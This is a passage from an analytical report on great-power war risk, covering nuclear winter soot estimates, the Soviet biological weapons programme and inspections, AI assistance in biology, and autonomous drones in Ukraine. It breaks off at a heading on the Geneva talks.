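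A third team, from another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, linked a model of individual fire plumes to a climate model in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), assuming the same hundred bombs. According to ZME Science, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but hardly at all if the fires were in suburbs. The choice of target therefore accounts for a large part of the dispute, but it doesn't explain why Los Alamos found so little soot in the stratosphere even with plenty of fuel.

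A commenter on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* argued that the models disagree about whether a firestorm forms at all, so averaging their estimates gives an outcome that neither side expects. The commenter also suggested that about a hundred firestorms, a small fraction of the number of targets in a US–Russian war, might be enough to cause a serious nuclear winter. That number comes from models in which firestorms lift their soot efficiently, so it can't be evidence that they do.

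### The National Academies' review

In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review of the "non-fallout atmospheric effects of plausible scenarios for nuclear war" (quoted in Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies published the review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate cooling or deaths for any war, so its report supports neither the famine figures nor the Los Alamos results.

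The committee did criticise the scenarios behind much earlier research. Many studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today, and some assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals. The committee thought it more likely that countries would use about half their arsenals and that some warheads would fall outside cities. It proposed four starting points for future models: 2,000, 400, 150 and one detonation. It added that the real number could be much higher or lower in each case. At the report's launch, the committee called for less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

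Fewer warheads would probably produce less soot, but the cooling might not decrease in proportion, because once smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes little difference. The committee found the largest uncertainties in the fires, their smoke and how people would respond. It also noted that research on the oceans relies on a single Earth system model.

As its main remedy, it proposed that several teams run their models with the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do for global warming. Toon wrote in the abstract of his October 2026 lecture that no federal agency had set up a research programme. A United Nations scientific panel is updating the evidence, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

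### New results on the ozone layer

The most recent modelling focuses on ozone, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. In May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented simulations that also included organic carbon, a part of smoke that earlier studies had left out. Le Page (2026) reports in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* that an Indian–Pakistani war with 5 million tonnes of soot damaged ozone more than a US–Russian war with 16 million. Air rises more strongly in the tropics, so smoke from the Indian–Pakistani war climbed higher and stayed up longer. Assumptions about soot still differ widely between studies, and Zhuo's team gave the US–Russian war barely a tenth of the amount that Xia and colleagues did.

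Skin cancer would be a minor part of the toll. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimate up to 75,000 extra deaths in the century after the smallest war. After a war with 150 million tonnes of soot, they estimate about 17,000 fewer deaths, because the smoke blocks ultraviolet light at first. They assume that people would spend as much time outdoors as before and that nobody had died in the war or the famine. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter far more, but nobody has included it in the famine estimates.

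### What the soot estimates change

Even without nuclear winter, a US–Russian war on the scale of the 2022 study would kill about 360 million people directly, more than five times as many as World War II. If 16 million tonnes of soot had the same effect as in Xia and colleagues' South Asian scenario, famine would raise the total to about 1.3 billion. With 150 million tonnes, it would be around 5.7 billion. Expected deaths therefore differ by a factor of about 16 between the lowest and highest positions in the dispute over soot. For the hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan, estimates range from 27 million to about 280 million deaths, and much of the difference comes from the assumption about trade.

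Hundreds of millions of direct deaths would be intolerable to almost anyone, so the case against permanent rivalry doesn't depend on the highest figures. How high the smoke rises matters more for who would die. If it stays low, most of the victims live in the countries at war or depend on them for food. If it reaches the stratosphere, a regional war can harm food supplies more in other countries than in those fighting it. With 27 million tonnes of soot, food calories in the model fall by about 60% in China and 81% in Russia, but rise slightly in India and by over a fifth in Pakistan, before counting the damage from the bombs. The great powers would then have a strong interest in preventing a war they took no part in.

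Nuclear winter could also strengthen deterrence, because an attacker might starve even if its enemy never fired back. The United States would lose 79% of its food calories and Russia 89% if a war produced 47 million tonnes of soot, less than a third of the amount in the largest scenario. This prospect would restrain leaders only if they believed the models, and the Los Alamos results give them a reason to doubt those models.

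Few analysts infer extinction from nuclear war alone. In the worst of the 2022 scenarios, roughly a billion people would still have enough to eat. In the model, Australian wheat does well, New Zealand suffers less than most countries, and the worst of the cold passes within about a decade. To kill everyone, a war would have to harm the survivors in some other way. Toon thinks nearly everyone on the planet could die, a higher toll than the famine models project. He compares the effects of the smoke to those of the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, though he describes the asteroid's as more extreme. About a quarter of known species survived the asteroid.

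*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* rated nuclear war followed by famine as having "extinction potential", though it considered extinction improbable. The commission relied on expert opinion and a 2022 forecasting tournament, according to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), so its rating adds little to the physical evidence.

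### What the models omit

Some omissions make the famine estimates too high. Xia and colleagues did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops or building greenhouses, or for foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein grown from bacteria. Any of these could save many lives if governments could expand production within a year or so. The study also didn't subtract the people killed by the bombs from the number who would need food.

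Other omissions make the estimated death toll too low. The crop model leaves out killing frosts and shortages of fuel, fertiliser and seed. Both the famine study and the National Academies' review leave out radioactive fallout. Toon estimates that fallout would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, which would still be tens of millions in a large war.

The study assumes that food trade stops but the rest of the economy keeps working. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that even a limited exchange could cause water and power systems to fail and food prices to rise sharply far from any explosion. These failures would not require soot in the stratosphere, so even if Los Alamos is right about the smoke, a war that closed ports and wrecked the financial system could still cause famine in countries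 that import their food.

None of these models includes other weapons of mass destruction used in the same war, such as a contagious biological weapon spreading among people weakened by hunger.

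## What archives and inspections reveal about biological weapons

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union built the world's largest biological weapons programme, even though its main rival, the United States, had just given up its own. This makes it the best test of whether rivalry leads states to arm in secret despite a ban.

### The ban and the build-up

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stockpile by 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then helped the United States rewrite the British draft. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) notes that the two superpowers cut from it a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections. The resulting Biological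 Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

At the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation the government passed off as civilian. At least seven factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

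The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, before the rivalry with the United States. By the late 1960s it was achieving little, and some senior officers wanted to close it because they thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the programme's revival largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics, a field that Stalin and Khrushchev had crippled by backing the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, needed an argument against the officers who wanted to close it.

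Both men could argue that the Americans would turn the new genetics into weapons. That argument was persuasive to a military that routinely copied American technology, and it would have been much harder to make without a technologically advanced enemy. But rivalry did not make the Soviet programme inevitable, since the United States was in the same rivalry and made the opposite decision, partly because its officials saw little military use for biological weapons.

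The expansion also came as relations were improving. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credit and technology for a while but would continue its massive military programmes. Better relations between rivals therefore do not guarantee that secret work will stop.

### What Soviet leaders believed about the United States

Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote the main history of the programme, interviewed many of its former scientists. All those who had worked in the secret laboratories had attended briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some thought this was crude propaganda. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength,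 which helped generals get funding. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme was over.

American agencies had encouraged Soviet suspicions. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological programme, a double agent passed on messages claiming that it was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA found out about the operation in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year.

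Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 book that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since false reports might have enlarged one part of a programme that would have grown anyway. Leitenberg based his later conclusion on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the deception. That omission is weak evidence, because the papers were written at least 15 years after the decision. The records of the decision are still secret.

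Soviet spies never found a site in the United States that could have housed a secret biological weapons programme, yet the Soviet programme continued for two more decades. If Soviet leaders believed there was an American programme, the security dilemma was worse than Jervis described, because they still felt threatened after their rival had disarmed in front of the press. If they did not believe it, they probably wanted a weapon that nobody else had.

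### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence blamed a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States. The biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found it plausible but wanted more evidence. They were able to investigate in the city in 1992.

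The KGB had confiscated the hospital records of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and an official list of 68 people whose relatives had received compensation. Its count of 66 deaths excludes three people on the list whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and includes one unidentified man from the autopsy notes.

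The team then traced the anthrax to an airborne release from the laboratory by mapping where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 they could place, including some survivors, 60 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the patients lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. That Monday was the only day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness when the wind blew along the strip.

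Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president from 1991, had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak. In 1992 he publicly acknowledged that military research had caused it, which American analysts took as a final vindication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). Settling the cause of an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city had taken 13 years, and a programme without such an accident would have been much harder to expose.

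### Inspections that stopped short

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Soviet leaders as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied it existed, though Politburo papers show he knew about it. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to keep up the deception. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention and promised to abolish it, but the officials who ran it kept their posts.

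David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in all the inspections that followed Pasechnik's defection, describes them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. An American and British team first visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Negotiating the terms had taken so long that the hosts had time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, staff cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At another, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. A Soviet team then toured four American sites, saw derelict equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping its programme in reserve.

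In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to non-military sites and began to negotiate access to military ones. American and British teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found signs of biological weapons work after 1975, including large-scale production. Russian inspectors, in return, visited three American sites and one British one. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its trade secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The American and British teams never entered Russia's military laboratories, which were the core of the programme.

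The process ended in 1996 with a letter from Russia's foreign minister that Washington did not answer. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for its collapse. Kelly also faults Russia, for refusing to give a full account of its past work, but thinks all three governments lost the will to continue. Kelly also thinks the return visits weakened the process from the start by turning an investigation of one country into an exchange of accusations.

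The inspections confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they reached, and they led to the destruction of some equipment. At the civilian sites, foreign aid achieved more than the inspections. American and European programmes paid to convert these sites to peaceful work, which gave outsiders regular access and a good idea of what the scientists were doing. The military sites received no aid of this kind and are still closed to outsiders.

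### Why the convention has no verification

The convention has no inspectors partly because states negotiated it before the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection of any kind of weapon. It did not do so until 1986 and 1987, according to CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The other reason is that weapons laboratories are much harder to identify than missile silos. Kelly doubted that any procedure yet devised could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

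From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. Kelly believed that the drug industry's anger about the Pfizer visits contributed to the rejection. Klotz (2019) objects that the protocol's main purpose was transparency and that it would have given states a way to deal with unfounded accusations. Its visits might well have missed a programme hidden in military laboratories, as the visits of the 1990s did. They could still have helped to clear innocent laboratories, which matters when rivals keep accusing each other.

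Talks resumed after a review conference in 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's series of daily reports, describes the August 2026 session. By its end, delegates had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5% of a draft, but any delegation can block the whole text. Russia and Iran had objected at earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned language about legally binding verification. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned that if the December session fails, years of work could be lost. Even if it succeeds, there will be no inspectors yet, because the draft's only step on verification is to set up another group to discuss it.

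Guthrie also points out that biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and partly credits the convention. But according to CISSM, at least half a dozen countries had decided to develop them by the end of the 1980s.

### Accusations and denials today

In its April 2025 report on arms-control compliance, the US State Department (2025) judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It also raised concerns about Iran and China. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department found that nobody has verified that China dismantled an offensive programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. China says it has never had such a programme.

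Russia rejects the accusations too. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes Russia's foreign ministry dismissing the 2021 edition of the report as "information noise". Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and described the Soviet programme as purely defensive.

In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported Russia's own accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that had studied the organisms that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. The map is weak evidence, because public-health laboratories study dangerous diseases to detect and treat them, and the convention allows this.

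The American findings are hard to judge because most of the evidence is secret. American intelligence was right about Sverdlovsk but wrong in 2003, when it reported that Iraq had biological weapons. Russia's closed laboratories justify suspicion, but outsiders can't tell from the secrecy what happens inside them. Secrecy also makes ordinary accidents look sinister. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports conflicting official accounts of how an employee of a Russian plague institute died.

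### Would a great power use a contagious weapon?

At least one state has used contagious weapons in war. Japan spread plague and cholera in China during World War II, and some of its own soldiers fell ill. No one has shown that the Soviet Union used a contagious weapon in war, but it prepared both smallpox and plague for use.

Zilinskas reports what former Soviet scientists thought these weapons were for, though none of them had seen the war plans. One possible use was against Americans who had survived a nuclear war and were separated from the Soviet Union by an ocean. He reasons that planners would have avoided attacking China with a disease that spread easily from person to person, because it could have crossed into neighbouring countries. If this is right, the danger to their own side restrained Soviet planners, but it would have restrained them least after a nuclear war, when they had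 little left to lose.

Leitenberg's findings give reason to doubt the American scenario. He found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a long-range missile that carried a biological warhead. He concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China, where an epidemic could have spread back to Soviet territory much more easily.

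The Soviet biological weapons programme endangered the country's own people even in peacetime. In 1937 a military scientist caught plague while testing a vaccine, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people, and all three died. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from an open-air weapons test and spread among civilians. An epidemic seems more likely to start from an accident like these than from a deliberate attack by a great power in a limited war.

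### Could biological weapons deter?

Zilinskas points out that the Soviet programme could not serve as a deterrent because it was secret. Moscow had come close to openly threatening to use biological weapons only once. In 1938, long before the convention, the defence commissar Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was ready to retaliate with gas and germs if an enemy used them first. Other Soviet leaders thought this a serious indiscretion.

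A state that revealed biological weapons today would admit to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention and give its rivals time to prepare vaccines and treatments. Its threat would also be less certain than a nuclear one, because epidemics are harder to predict than explosions. The threat might still have some value for a government without nuclear weapons, but it would add very little for a great power that already has them.

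Waltz's defence of nuclear weapons therefore does not apply to biological weapons, which risk accidents and epidemics but do little to keep the peace. Nuclear retaliation might deter a biological attack, but only if the victim could tell who was responsible. Tracing an outbreak can take a long time even when the source is a known military laboratory, as it did at Sverdlovsk.

### What AI changes

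Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models over 39 sessions. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group would have needed about 13 finishers for the difference to be statistically significant.

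The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic treated that model as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. This does not contradict the trial, because it concerns a stronger model and is a judgement about what precautions to take. Neither result shows how much AI would help a government's experienced scientists.

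For great powers, the bigger changes may be in what experts can design and how easily a state can hide the work. The chair of the August 2026 talks told delegates about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) calls for new measures under the convention to cover risks from AI as well as attacks on agriculture and equipment. AI could also make secret programmes harder to expose. A defector finally gave Western governments enough evidence to confront Moscow, and a programme that uses AI could need fewer scientists, leaving fewer who might defect.

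## What current wars show about autonomous weapons

Soldiers in Ukraine film many of their drone strikes, so outsiders know a good deal about the weapons. They can less easily establish how much a drone does without its operator, because the video rarely shows whether a person or a program was steering.

### What the machines do without an operator

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small remote-controlled aircraft that an operator flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres of flight. To get around this, armies use drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the operator in control to the end, or software that locks on to a target the operator has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way.

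Russia's Lancet attack drone uses Nvidia processors to recognise targets in the final phase of flight, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the Russian and Ukrainian armies using AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense if a person still chooses the target, but an army could remove that step by changing the software.

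Armies have a strong reason to automate the last stretch of a drone's flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that doing so raises an FPV drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If a drone costs $550 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,700. If automation doubled the price but raised the hit rate to 75%, each hit would cost about $1,500. Reported hit rates come largely from soldiers and manufacturers, though, and independent tests in combat are rare.

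Drones have also begun to cooperate. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. The software let small groups of drones, usually three, decide among themselves when each would strike, after a person had authorised the attack. Kempkey and colleagues write that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm.

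| System | What the software does | What a person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | Keeps the drone stable | Steers and picks the target | Strong |
| FPV drone with final guidance | Steers to the chosen target | Picks the target | Strong for use, weaker for hit rates |
| Long-range attack drone | Follows a route, sometimes without satellite navigation | Chooses the target before launch | Strong |
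| Interceptor drone | Sometimes steers the last stretch | Usually flies it and picks the target | Strong for use, weaker for autonomy |
| Ground robot | Sometimes helps with driving | Drives, aims and fires | Strong |
| Coordinated group | Divides up tasks and times the strikes | Authorises the attack | Press reports |
| Drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Everything after launch | Launches it | Isolated, unconfirmed reports |

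Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons have been used in war. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At a press conference, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross could not confirm that such weapons had ever been used, Swissinfo reports. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. It fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it homes in on radio signals, which are much easier to identify than a soldier who may be trying to surrender.

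### Production, prices and the robot assault

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025 for roughly $2.5 billion, or about $550 each. That was three times as many as it bought in 2024. Russia makes a larger drone, based on Iran's Shahed, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. CNN reported in August 2025, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, that the main Russian factory was making over 5,000 a month and that the price had dropped from about $200,000 to $70,000 in three years. These estimates come from Russia's enemy, but the size of Russian attacks makes the production figure plausible.

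Shooting down a $70,000 drone with a Patriot missile costs about $4 million, so Ukraine turned to small interceptor drones that ram attacking drones or explode beside them. The interceptors' makers quote prices of a few thousand dollars each. In July 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky set a production target of 500 to 1,000 interceptors a day. Interceptors make attack harder, which matters for the security dilemma.

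Ground robots mostly carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but some carry machine guns or explosives. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, and in July 2025 another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that unmanned machines had captured a Russian position with no infantry and no Ukrainian losses. He also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months.

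Zelensky speaks for one side in the war and gave few details. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that an army can take a position without sending soldiers, not that machines choose whom to attack. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes the robots in Ukraine as firmly under human control.

### Could machines fight too fast for leaders?

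In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that rival swarms could react to each other and start fighting before anyone could intervene. They compared this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. If each swarm treated the other's manoeuvres as an attack, a standoff could become a battle without an order from either government.

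No war is known to have produced such an exchange. So far, software has mainly sped up the search for targets. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to Kempkey and colleagues. People then decide what to attack. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their war with Iran and aim to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The newspaper took the hourly figure from other media and gave no source for the number of targets struck.

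If 100 officers shared 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have six minutes per target, which may be too little to catch a mistake. That pace is a serious danger to civilians, but it is weak evidence that political leaders lose control of escalation, because they had already decided to start the war and could still order a halt.

Air defence is closer to what Altmann and Sauer feared, since an incoming missile leaves very little time to think. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The victims were allies, so the error did not lead to more fighting. If the jet had belonged to a rival during a crisis, that rival might have taken the shootdown for a deliberate attack.

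People also make this kind of mistake, as defenders of autonomy can point out. The Russian pilot who fired at a British plane in 2022 had misread an ambiguous radio message. Programming a machine to wait for a clear message could make some incidents less likely. But a fault in shared software could affect every weapon that uses it at the same moment, rather than a single aircraft.

### Does sparing soldiers make force easier to choose?

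A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers has one less reason to avoid fighting. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of this claim because the armies were already at war when they bought most of their robots. Britain's defence ministry estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025, and the Kremlin kept fighting, so fear of casualties was evidently not what limited its use of force.

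Decisions by governments that were not already fighting each other are better evidence. From 2004 the United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, where it was unwilling to send large numbers of troops. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Sending piloted bombers would have been a far graver step, although Russia denied targeting Poland. During their four-day conflict in May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones on a large scale for the first time. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in one night.

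Drones can also make it easier not to retaliate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a planned strike. He said the strike could have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If Iran had killed an American crew, he would have been under much more pressure to go ahead.

Drones therefore probably lead to more small attacks but a milder response to each, a result that would resemble the stability–instability paradox. The total risk depends on which effect is larger, which nobody has measured. All of these cases involve remotely controlled or pre-programmed weapons. Autonomy adds to the effect mainly by letting a state send many more weapons than it has pilots for.

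### Drones against nuclear forces

In the June 2025 attack on Russian bombers that Wan described, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks parked near air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that it had hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10. Operators steered the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, and Ukraine said software would take over if the connection failed.

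A year earlier, in May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radars that warn Russia of nuclear missiles. A state without nuclear weapons can thus use cheap weapons to reach parts of a great power's nuclear forces.

Destroying a second-strike capability is much harder. Bombers carry only about a tenth of Russia's deployed warheads. Most of the rest are on missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers, or on submarines. A small drone can't break open a silo, mobile launchers can hide, and submarines are extremely hard to find on patrol, though they are exposed in port.

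Suppose a country has 300 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. About 15 would survive on average, and the chance that none would is roughly one in five million. This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a single breakthrough in tracking them, or the loss of the communications they all rely on, could endanger them all at once. Swarms might one day search forests and oceans continuously, but no current war has tested this.

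Attacks on bombers and radars could be dangerous even if they leave plenty of missiles intact, because a leader whose warning system has stopped working may fear that worse is coming. Russia's nuclear doctrine, as revised in November 2024, allows Moscow to consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy disrupts its ability to retaliate, or launches massed aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Russia nevertheless answered Ukraine's June 2025 attack with conventional strikes. That is reassuring, but Russian leaders might interpret the same attack very differently if it came from the United States, which could follow it with nuclear missiles.

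### Could a swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke thought swarms alone were unlikely to kill on a global scale in the near term, because limited production and high costs kept them from competing with existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw much more danger in combining military AI with nuclear weapons, and described six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

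Drone production has since grown enormously. If Ukraine used all 4.5 million FPV drones it planned to buy in 2025, and they caused every Russian casualty that year, it used about 11 drones per casualty. At that rate, killing as many people as World War II did would take more than 700 million drones. That is around 160 times Ukraine's planned purchases, but the drones would cost about $400 billion, less than half of annual American military spending.

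This comparison is very rough. Other weapons caused some of the casualties and many of the victims survived, so the true number of drones per death is higher. But civilians would be easier to kill than soldiers, who have jammers and trenches. Transport is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because most FPV drones fly no more than about 20 kilometres and an attacker would have to bring hundreds of millions of them within range. About 800 nuclear warheads could directly kill as many people, at the average rate in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, and Russia and the United States each have more than twice that number deployed. Maas and his co-authors' conclusion still holds, though falling prices have weakened the part of their argument that relied on cost.

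### How smaller wars could feed a great-power war

Most of the fighting that shapes these weapons happens outside direct conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could raise the risk of a war between great powers as AI improves. They use two models. In the first, a particular war escalates in steps:

risk = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those in which pressure to escalate builds up × (1 − share that leaders defuse)

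Suppose that four such wars begin each year, 10% of them draw in rival great powers, 10% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse 95% of the resulting crises. A great-power war would then start about once in 500 years. If leaders defused only 90%, the risk would double. A small drop in leaders' success at defusing crises can therefore raise the risk as much as doubling the number of wars.

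The second model leaves individual wars aside. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the share that become wars, and then by a factor for how much smaller wars destabilise relations. A factor of 1 means no effect. Kempkey and colleagues describe three pathways through these models:

- **Proxy escalation.** Great powers back opposing sides and come into contact by accident, or an ally drags them in. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships at Second Thomas Shoal, in the South China Sea, could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. AI could add to the danger through misidentified targets and shorter decision times.
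- **Worsening relations.** Smaller wars shift alliances, spread disinformation and wear down the rules that restrain states. AI makes convincing fakes cheap, which could make it harder for rivals to trust each other's messages in a crisis.
- **Weapons testing.** Armies develop AI weapons in real wars and pass on what they learn, which gives rivals a reason to arm. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the factory that makes Russia's Shahed-type drones.

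The Cold War is the main counterexample to the first pathway. Kempkey and colleagues count dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. They argue that the risk was high but leaders managed it, helped by time to think and established channels of communication that AI-enabled war might erode. Some of their evidence is weak. For example, the 1,152 false alarms they cite in American warning systems from 1977 to 1984 don't show that proxy wars were dangerous.

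The record doesn't rule out their argument. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 7% chance of becoming a superpower war, there was about a 5% chance that none would. The count of zero also depends on leaving out Korea, which Pinker counted as a great-power war.

Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. The fighting in Ukraine seems to favour defenders, because cheap drones inflict very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, and Jervis's theory implies that an advantage for defence should ease rivalry. They also cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who doubts that military AI spending has grown fast enough to count as an arms race. Their probability terms describe how confident they are that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise, and they give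 no numerical estimate of the risk of great-power war.

### The talks in Geneva

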